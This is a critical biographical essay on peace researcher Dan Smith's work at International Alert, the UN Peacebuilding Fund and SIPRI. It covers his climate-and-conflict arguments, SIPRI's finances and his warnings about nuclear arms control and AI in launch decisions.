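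The OECD guidance describes one case that supports Smith's argument for looking at the whole aid effort and another that weakens it. In Southern Sudan, between 65 and 85 per cent of aid from 2005 to 2010 went to traditional social and economic work. Donors were careful not to inflame ethnic tensions, but a lack of services was not a significant cause of the fighting. That kind of mistake is visible only to someone looking at the whole effort. In Tajikistan, a charity rebuilt almost 60 per cent of a region's damaged houses after the civil war, starting with the worst-hit villages. Then a man with a Kalashnikov came to ask why it was favouring the side his clan had defeated. The project was very successful by its output, and an evaluator could have discovered the harm by studying that project alone. Smith would probably reply that a decent analysis of the conflict would have prevented the harm.

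Later research makes his rule look too sweeping. In *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (2014), Blattman, Hartman and Blair tested a programme that taught Liberians ways to settle disputes. Randomly chosen communities received it first, and a year later they had resolved more land disputes and had less violence than the others, though also more unofficial punishment. So researchers can measure a project's local effects, but they can't tell from this study whether Liberia as a whole became less likely to return to war, which was the part Smith thought impossible to measure. *Evaluating Peace Mediation and Peacebuilding*, a more recent guide, still advises against assessing impact at the project level.

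### International Alert

Smith moved to London the week after the Asker seminar. He had spent part of 2003 in Athens, where he hoped to set up a centre for research and dialogue, and had found International Alert's advertisement in *The Economist*.

Smith told Tønnesson that Alert's income fell £200,000 to £400,000 short each year, or 5 to 10 per cent, which implies a budget of about £4 million. He said that strokes of luck had saved the charity while it used up its reserves. Early in 2005, however, it had to save about £200,000. It could not take this from project grants, so it cut administrators' jobs. Smith disliked doing this because the administrators had done nothing wrong, redundancy payments delayed the savings, and a smaller office might manage money less well. By September he could tell the staff that he foresaw no more redundancies.

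After that, by Smith's figures, Alert grew from 16 or 17 countries to 26 and from 75 or 80 staff to around 215, while the London office barely expanded. If those numbers are right, Alert deepened its work more than it spread it, going from fewer than five staff per country to more than eight. The board approved the expansion plan on the Thursday before Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, but Alert still met its targets.

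Smith's staff numbers are probably roughly right, since he was the director, but the growth was not all his doing. By the OECD's incomplete count, aid for conflict prevention and peacebuilding rose from about $650 million in 2000 to more than $1.6 billion in 2005. A competent peacebuilding charity would probably have grown in those years under most directors, though one with no financial reserves might have closed before it could grow.

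None of this shows that Alert reduced violence. Smith thinks Alert was part of an "expansion of the zone of peace" that lasted until about 2010 or 2011. The best reason to doubt this is his own argument in the Utstein report that no one can trace a country's peace to one organisation's projects. For the same reason, it would be unfair to blame Alert for the renewed increase in wars afterwards.

### The UN Peacebuilding Fund

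In 2007 Smith joined the Advisory Group of the UN Peacebuilding Fund on the British government's nomination, and he chaired it in 2010 and 2011. The UN had created the fund in 2006 for countries coming out of war, or at risk of sliding back into it, where other money was slow to arrive. It pays for activities such as carrying out peace agreements, promoting reconciliation, providing work for former fighters and restoring basic public services.

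The Secretary-General appointed up to ten people to the group. They advised on whether the fund was allocating money quickly and sensibly and examined its financial and performance reports, but they could not approve projects or release money. The UN's Peacebuilding Support Office ran the fund, and for larger programmes a committee of UN and government officials in the country chose the projects. Smith could therefore advise on how the fund worked but did not control it, so its successes and failures are a poor basis for judging him.

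In the Utstein report, Smith cited World Bank research that a country can absorb the most aid between about the fourth and eighth years after a war. Donors, however, lose interest after a couple of years. He suggested a trust fund to collect money while donors were still interested and spend it later. The Peacebuilding Fund also pools donors' money in advance, but it puts more emphasis on making the first grants quickly.

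### *A Climate of Conflict*

*A Climate of Conflict* (Smith and Vivekananda, 2007) connected Alert's work to global warming. Janani Vivekananda was Smith's colleague at Alert, which paid for the report out of its core funding. She and Smith examined what they called the consequences of consequences. A drought or a shorter growing season first reduces the harvest. A capable government can bring in food, help farmers change crops and compensate those who lose most. A poor or badly run one can't, so people lose their livelihoods, and some of them move to places where others already use the land and water. Such a government is also bad at settling the quarrels that follow, some of which turn violent.

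On this account, climate change adds to existing pressures, and better government can break the chain at several points, so a single solution can address both problems. For instance, a village council that can share scarce water fairly helps people adapt to drought and keep the peace.

They looked for countries where the effects of climate change would combine with economic, social and political weakness. They listed 46 countries, with 2.7 billion people, at high risk of violent conflict, and another 56, with 1.2 billion people, at risk of political instability. "It is about half the countries in the world," Smith told Reuters, in *Climate change ups war risk in many states* (2007).

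Such a list may help an aid agency decide where to look first, but it is nearly impossible to test. "High risk" gives neither a probability nor a date, and several of the 46 were already at war, so further fighting there would prove little about the effect of climate. The claim also became stronger in the press. The report, as quoted in Global Dashboard's *New report on climate and conflict* (2007), describes climate effects "interacting with economic, social and political problems", while the Guardian (2007) wrote of countries at risk of war "because of climate change". Smith made a similarly strong claim when he told the paper that conflict triggered by climate change was "already upon us". He also suggested that the loss of farmland would cause rebellions in Russia like those in Chechnya, although the Chechen wars were mainly about independence.

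Alert returned to the subject with three other institutes in *A New Climate for Peace* (2015), a report for the foreign ministers of the G7, the group of large rich democracies. It describes seven risks, including volatile food prices and disputes over shared rivers. Another is that climate policy itself may cause conflict, for example when a biofuel plantation pushes farmers off their land.

### The dispute with Gleditsch

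Nils Petter Gleditsch, who had helped bring Smith to PRIO, thought claims like these went well beyond the evidence. In *Whither the Weather?* (2012), his introduction to a collection of new studies, he found only limited support for the idea that climate change had an important influence on armed conflict.

Most such studies follow many countries over several decades, recording rainfall, temperature, income, type of government and any outbreak of fighting. If drought causes war, a country should have more outbreaks after dry years than after normal ones, after allowing for the other factors. The difference was often small or disappeared when the test changed slightly, whereas poverty and a recent war predicted new fighting much better. Gleditsch's side distrusts arguments from single wars, because someone who studies only wars will usually find a bad harvest beforehand and miss the droughts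 that passed peacefully. For example, Kevane and Gray showed in *Darfur: Rainfall and Conflict* (2008) that the rains in Darfur, one of the cases in *A Climate of Conflict*, had dropped sharply around 1970, some thirty years before the war.

Smith told Tønnesson that Gleditsch had "got it completely wrong" for years. He thinks the method is inappropriate and a study of 160 countries over 50 years is bound to be flawed, because the future climate will differ from the past. He is right that ordinary dry years can't show what happens when a region heats up permanently and harvests fail in several countries at once.

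But the objection also undermines Smith's belief that weak governments handle shocks badly and slide into violence, because that belief comes from watching the past too. And when he said in 2007 that climate conflict had already arrived, he was making a claim about the present, which historical data can test.

Not all statisticians agreed with Gleditsch either. Burke and colleagues, in *Warming Increases the Risk of Civil War in Africa* (2009), found more war in hotter years and projected that war would increase by about half by 2030. Halvard Buhaug of PRIO replied in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars* (2010) that the result did not hold under other reasonable definitions of war and other model designs.

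Mach and colleagues brought together experts from both camps, including Burke and Buhaug, for *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (*Nature*, 2019). The eleven experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 per cent of the risk of armed conflict over the previous century. They thought low development, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence all mattered much more. Their view of the past is closer to Gleditsch's. They put the chance that climate would substantially increase the risk at 13 per cent with 2°C of warming and 26 per cent with 4°C. These estimates give Smith some support, although they are averages of expert opinion about conditions nobody has seen.

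Other studies suggest that he was roughly right about how climate change contributes to conflict but overestimated the scale of its effect. Von Uexkull and colleagues, in *Civil Conflict Sensitivity to Growing-Season Drought* (2016), found that drought had little effect on the risk of conflict for most groups in Africa and Asia, but that it made continued fighting more likely among groups that depended on farming and among politically excluded groups in very poor countries. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, concluded that climate hazards had contributed to conflicts within countries, but that their influence was small compared with that of politics and economics.

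Smith continued to make his argument at SIPRI, where it informed a large project called *Environment of Peace*. In *This Time Is Different! Or Is It?* (2021), Gleditsch weighed the old fear that scarcity brings war against the record of human invention, trade and cooperation, and remained fairly optimistic about the future. They disagree partly over how much badly governed countries can be expected to adapt, and the evidence for optimism is weakest for those countries.

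## Directing SIPRI, 2015–2025: a wider research agenda and warnings of a new arms race

In the summer of 2014 Smith's wife, who is Swedish, asked whether they could leave London before too long, and he began to think about consultancy work in Stockholm. He told Tønnesson that he then found SIPRI was advertising for a director, with a deadline at the end of that week. He wrote his application in a hotel in Beirut and sent it about half an hour before the deadline. He had ignored the previous advertisement, but SIPRI had since added peace and development to its older work on weapons, and the mixture intrigued him. He started as director on 1 September 2015.

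### The crisis before he arrived

Smith says he learned at his interview that SIPRI had been in crisis and was "really in a pretty poor shape". By his account, director Tilman Brück and the board chairman had left by mutual agreement to end the crisis, but the structural weaknesses remained.

SIPRI's Governing Board sounded much more positive about Brück, a development economist, when it announced his departure in 2014. It credited him with restructuring the institute, founding the Stockholm Forum and overcoming "a severe financial crisis", and it wanted his temporary successor to continue his reforms. Its chairman, Göran Lennmarker, resigned at the same time.

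The yearly accounts don't fit the board's version very well. SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2014* (2015) lists a small surplus for 2012, the year before Brück took over, then losses of 1.6 million kronor in 2013 and 0.8 million in 2014, on income of a little over 50 million. The board may have meant a shortfall that Brück averted before it showed up in the accounts. But boards are usually generous in farewell statements, and this one also decided to have an outside expert review the whole institute. Smith's description seems closer to the truth, although the losses were modest. Neither he nor the board explains why both men left at once.

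Ian Anthony, a SIPRI researcher, ran the institute as interim director for more than a year before Smith took over. In SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2015* (2016), Smith reported that the institute was back in surplus by the end of 2015, but warned that most of the money would go on renovating the offices. Anthony deserves much of the credit for the surplus because he was in charge for eight months of that year. The board that recruited Smith included Mary Kaldor, who had helped him write his first grant proposal forty years earlier. Peace research is a small field, and it is not clear what part she played in choosing him.

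### Growth, and then losses

SIPRI's income roughly doubled under Smith. The table draws on SIPRI's *Annual Review 2015* (2016) and on the fuller accounts in its *Annual Report for 2024*, Smith's last full year as director.

| | 2015 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (million kronor) | 55.3 | 112.9 | 104.5 |
| of which core grant | 24.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| of which project funding | 30.3 | 83.5 | 71.8 |
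| Surplus or loss | +1.4 | −4.6 | −6.0 |
| Reserves at year's end | 5.6 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| Employees | 48 | 82 | 76 |
| Research staff | 34 | 52 | 49 |

Swedish prices rose by nearly 30 per cent between 2015 and 2023, so the real growth in income was closer to 60 per cent. Nearly all of that growth came from projects, as at PRIO, because the core grant did not keep up with inflation. Media coverage grew even faster, from about 16,800 stories in 2015 to more than 69,300 in 2024, if SIPRI counted them the same way in both years.

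Then the Swedish foreign ministry cut a separate strategic grant from 32.5 million kronor in 2022 to 15 million in 2024. Smith reduced the staff and set up a unit to help researchers find money, and SIPRI went from 56 grant applications to 114 in two years. It still lost money in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 loss would have been about 8.8 million kronor if SIPRI had not begun counting work on its databases as an asset that year.

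At the end of 2024 the reserves would have covered about 20 days of spending, down from 38 days at the end of 2015. As a share of income, the 2024 loss was almost four times the one in 2014, when Smith thought the institute was in poor shape. He was hardly to blame for the ministry's decision, but he left SIPRI much larger than he had found it, with smaller reserves relative to its spending.

### A wider agenda

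SIPRI had begun to widen its research agenda before Smith arrived. It started its programme on security and development in late 2013 and held the first Stockholm Forum, a conference for diplomats, aid officials and researchers, in March 2014. About 220 people took part that year. Smith attended an early session as a guest and was impressed. The event later became the Stockholm Forum on Peace and Development, and in 2024 it drew 500 participants and 82 partner organisations.

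Smith contributed more to the environmental work, a subject he brought from International Alert. Its largest product was *Environment of Peace* (2022), a report by many authors on how environmental damage and insecurity worsen each other. Smith was lead author of its first part, *Elements of a Planetary Emergency*. Like *A New Climate for Peace*, it warned that green policies could cause conflicts. It did not settle his dispute with Gleditsch over how much climate change contributes to war.

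SIPRI also built up a programme on food, peace and security. With the Norwegian institute NUPI, it published fact sheets on climate risks in countries on the UN Security Council's agenda. Some of its research was very local, including 2024 studies of farming and peacebuilding in Somalia and of environmental dialogue between communities on the Nineveh Plains in Iraq.

SIPRI's work on artificial intelligence grew out of its research on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. That research began in early 2015, some months before Smith took over. That November, SIPRI launched a report on how governments should check the legality of such weapons. Its author, Vincent Boulanin, went on to lead much of the institute's research on AI.

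In February 2020 Smith and Sibylle Bauer, SIPRI's director of studies on armament and disarmament, chaired a roundtable on AI and strategic stability at the Munich Security Conference. According to SIPRI, participants discussed how a weaker nuclear state might use AI to make up for a smaller arsenal, and how a stronger one might use it to behave more provocatively. They also discussed how AI could make military activity easier to observe and lower the risk of accidental nuclear use. That June, Boulanin and colleagues published a long report on AI and nuclear risk, which Smith later cited.

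By 2024 Boulanin was directing a separate Governance of AI Programme. Its staff ran an exercise in which officials and outside experts worked through possible limits on autonomous weapons, and then published proposals for regulating these weapons. Vladislav Chernavskikh wrote on AI in nuclear forces, first alone and then, as SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) records, with Fei Su, Wilfred Wan and Jules Palayer. Smith's part was mostly to chair, raise money and publicise the work. He was a generalist who drew on the specialists' work in his own writing.

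### The Yearbook introductions

Smith used the opening chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook to describe the state of the world, and his assessments grew bleaker over the decade. In the 2016 edition, SIPRI could still point to the Minsk II ceasefire in Ukraine, which balanced recognised borders with decentralised government, though there were doubts about whether the parties would carry it out. By 2019 Smith was writing about a crisis in US–Russian arms control. In 2023 he complained that Western commentators treated Russia and China as a single bloc.

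His last introduction, *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge* (Smith 2025), contains his fullest account of the nuclear danger. The number of warheads worldwide had fallen from about 64,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,240, mainly because Russia and the United States were dismantling old ones. But the number available for use had begun to rise slowly, with China and India adding an estimated 108 in a year. Arms control between Russia and the United States was "now almost over", he wrote, and neither government seemed to want a replacement for New START.

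President Trump wanted China to join any new agreement, which Smith thought reasonable but very difficult. If the United States, Russia and China could each have 1,000 warheads, the United States would face 2,000 held by two rivals. If it had 2,000, it would have twice as many as each of them, and neither would accept that. Smith looked for a precedent in the naval treaty of 1922, which gave five powers different tonnages of warships, but those five had just fought on the winning side of the same war.

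He also thought that the number of warheads was becoming a poorer guide to who was ahead. The new competition would involve cyberspace, outer space and the oceans, and "the old largely numerical formulas of arms control will no longer suffice". Inspectors can't assess the quality of an opponent's software as easily as they can count missiles. Quantum sensors might one day find submarines in deep water, which would weaken a country's deterrent even if it kept all its warheads.

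Peierls's case for deterrence in 1981 depended on missile submarines being impossible to find. More than forty years later, Smith worried that they might become detectable. He still thought that starting a nuclear war could never be rational, but he now believed that secure retaliation had helped to keep the peace.

The submarine example is speculative. Smith cites an article in *Popular Mechanics* for it and qualifies it with "if so". Numerical limits would still be useful even if sensors improve, since a government that knows roughly what its rival has is less likely to build weapons for the worst case. Smith makes only the more defensible claim that such limits are no longer enough.

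### AI and the decision to launch

Smith's argument about AI mainly concerns speed. AI can process huge amounts of data quickly, which might help inspectors check that governments are keeping an agreement. It might also leave leaders less time to notice a mistake in a crisis. He concluded that "the careless adoption of AI could significantly increase nuclear risk".

Smith's example was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed five American missiles on their way in September 1983. Petrov did not fully trust the software, and he thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense, so he did not report it as real. Smith admitted nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had. He asked of future Petrovs and their commanders: "Given the emphasis on speed, will they have a place in the decision process?"

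In an interview for *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), Smith told the German broadcaster DW that there had to be a "red line" against letting AI make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. He thought probably all political and military leaders would agree.

They probably would, and that is a weakness of the proposal. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, not to decide whether to launch, and a government could give that job to a machine without crossing Smith's line. A president would still make the final decision, but perhaps with only a few minutes to make it and no one in the chain who had doubted the warning. Smith's question in the Yearbook covers this danger better than his red line does.

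Journalists often quoted a stronger version of his warning than the one in his published chapter. SIPRI's press release for the Yearbook, *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), quotes him as saying that the new race "carries much more risk and uncertainty than the last one". In the chapter, he says that the risks are "likely to be more diverse and more serious".

### "The new realism"

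In the study of international relations, realism usually means the view that states look after their own security and power because nobody else will. Smith instead called cooperation "the new realism", a phrase he had already used with Tønnesson in 2020, because no country can deal with climate change or pandemics alone. He did not think everybody had to join. If China and the European Union agreed on deep cuts in emissions, for instance, he expected others to follow. Small and medium-sized countries could form different coalitions for different problems.

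He conceded that this would not work for nuclear weapons, the chapter's main subject, because only the three great powers can make large cuts, and he described their diplomacy as "too much shouting and too little listening". He suggested taking seriously the possibility that Trump meant what he said about wanting nuclear reductions. He also wanted to train more diplomats in arms control and educate a public that had stopped worrying about the bomb, in the hope of winning hotlines, more openness and perhaps promises not to use nuclear weapons first. His aim of educating the public was close to what he had tried to do with fact sheets at CND in 1974.

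### The case for stronger deterrence

Many officials and strategists draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts and want the United States to put more warheads on its existing missiles. When Washington and Moscow signed New START in 2010, China had a small arsenal. It now has around 600 warheads and is quickly adding more. They argue that an American president may have to deter Russia and China at the same time, and that a limit designed for one opponent could leave too few weapons for two. They can also point out that Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, so agreeing to limits had not produced much cooperation.

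Smith objects to missile defence because a shield good enough to work would free its owner to use nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation, and because rivals will build more weapons to get round it. Supporters argue that even an imperfect shield would make a small attack less tempting, because the attacker could not be sure that any missile would get through. Smith's objection is strongest against a complete shield, which nobody has. A partial shield would give its owner less freedom to attack, but it may still start an arms race.

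In Europe the argument is often about Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s. Russia has since invaded Ukraine twice but has not invaded a NATO member. The comparison is imperfect because Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, but it understandably persuades people in Warsaw.

Later events have borne out Smith's forecast about arms control. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) put the total number of warheads in January 2026 at 12,187, slightly fewer than a year earlier, but the number available for use had risen from 9,614 to 9,745. In March President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said France would stop publishing its size. In May the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without an agreed document for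 the third time in a row.

It is too early to say whether the end of the treaty has made war more likely. The American and Russian stockpiles stayed roughly level during 2025, and any build-up after the treaty expired would take time to appear in the figures. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 supports both sides of the argument. Nuclear weapons did not prevent it, and India struck bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both governments then took steps to stop it from escalating.

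### Did SIPRI give up on peace?

The harshest critic of SIPRI in these years was Jan Oberg (or Øberg), a peace researcher and director of a small foundation, TFF. In *SIPRI's ongoing decay from peace to mainstream military security*, Oberg (2025) wrote that the institute had dropped its mandate and become one more centre for military security. He blamed years without "creative or moral leadership" and funding mainly from NATO governments. He thought it deceptive for SIPRI to call itself independent, and proposed renaming it the Stockholm International Military Security Institute. Johan Galtung had made a very similar joke about PRIO.

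Oberg relies on SIPRI's statutes, which give it the task of studying the kinds of conflict and cooperation that matter for peace and security between countries. The stated aim is to help people understand what makes peaceful solutions and a stable peace possible. The task easily covers research on weapons. SIPRI has done such research since the 1960s and published its first Yearbook in 1969, so if counting arms betrays peace research, the betrayal began long before Smith became director. Oberg has a better point about the aim, because a researcher can measure arms sales for years without learning much about how to make peace.

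His claim about money is probably true for 2024, when the Swedish state provided about 45 per cent of SIPRI's income and other governments another 21 per cent. But Sweden only joined NATO in March of that year. It had supplied about 65 per cent in 2015, so NATO membership can hardly explain a decline that Oberg had been describing since 2016.

The source of the money also doesn't show that donors influenced the findings, and Oberg gives no example of a result that SIPRI changed or suppressed. Smith's last introduction is hard to read as NATO propaganda, because in it he called Israel's offensive in Gaza "devastating", accused defenders of the international order of double standards, and was scathing about Trump. The more realistic worry is that a ministry able to halve a grant in two years has some power over an institute with 20 days of reserves, even if it never asks for anything.

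SIPRI worked on both deterrence and dialogue in 2024. That October, its security conference, which the British, Dutch and Irish embassies helped to host, was about deterrence, and the commander of France's land forces spoke at a seminar it held with the French embassy. Oberg could reasonably ask where the peace movement's ideas were at these events. But SIPRI also brought Chinese, Russian, American and European experts together to discuss reducing cyber risks, and it published on community dialogue in Iraq. The armament and disarmament department submitted 18 of the 41 grant applications that funders approved that year, more than any other department but less than half.

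Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister who chairs SIPRI's board, took the opposite view from Oberg. In SIPRI's (2025) announcement of Smith's successor, he said that Smith had "broadened the scope of SIPRI's research agenda" to include new technology, development and environmental change. The record supports him on the breadth, although SIPRI had taken up development and autonomous weapons before Smith arrived. His was a farewell statement, like the one the board had written for Brück, and it did not mention the losses.

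Oberg was just as scornful of the new director, Karim Haggag, a former Egyptian diplomat who taught at the American University in Cairo. Yet Haggag has since expressed a milder form of the same concern, warning in the Yearbook summary from SIPRI (2026) that governments' security agendas could pull peace research "towards being absorbed into defence research" or lead it to abandon human security.

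### After SIPRI

Haggag took over on 8 September 2025, at the end of Smith's second five-year term. Smith stayed in Stockholm and became a non-resident senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He has also worked with Nagasaki University, and he continued to publish articles in 2025 and 2026. UNIDIR's *Dan Smith* lists his current interests as mediation, ecological security, the new arms race, the crisis in the world order, and the politics of the Middle East and Northeast Asia. He is again helping opposing sides talk to each other, as he did in the Balkans in the 1990s.
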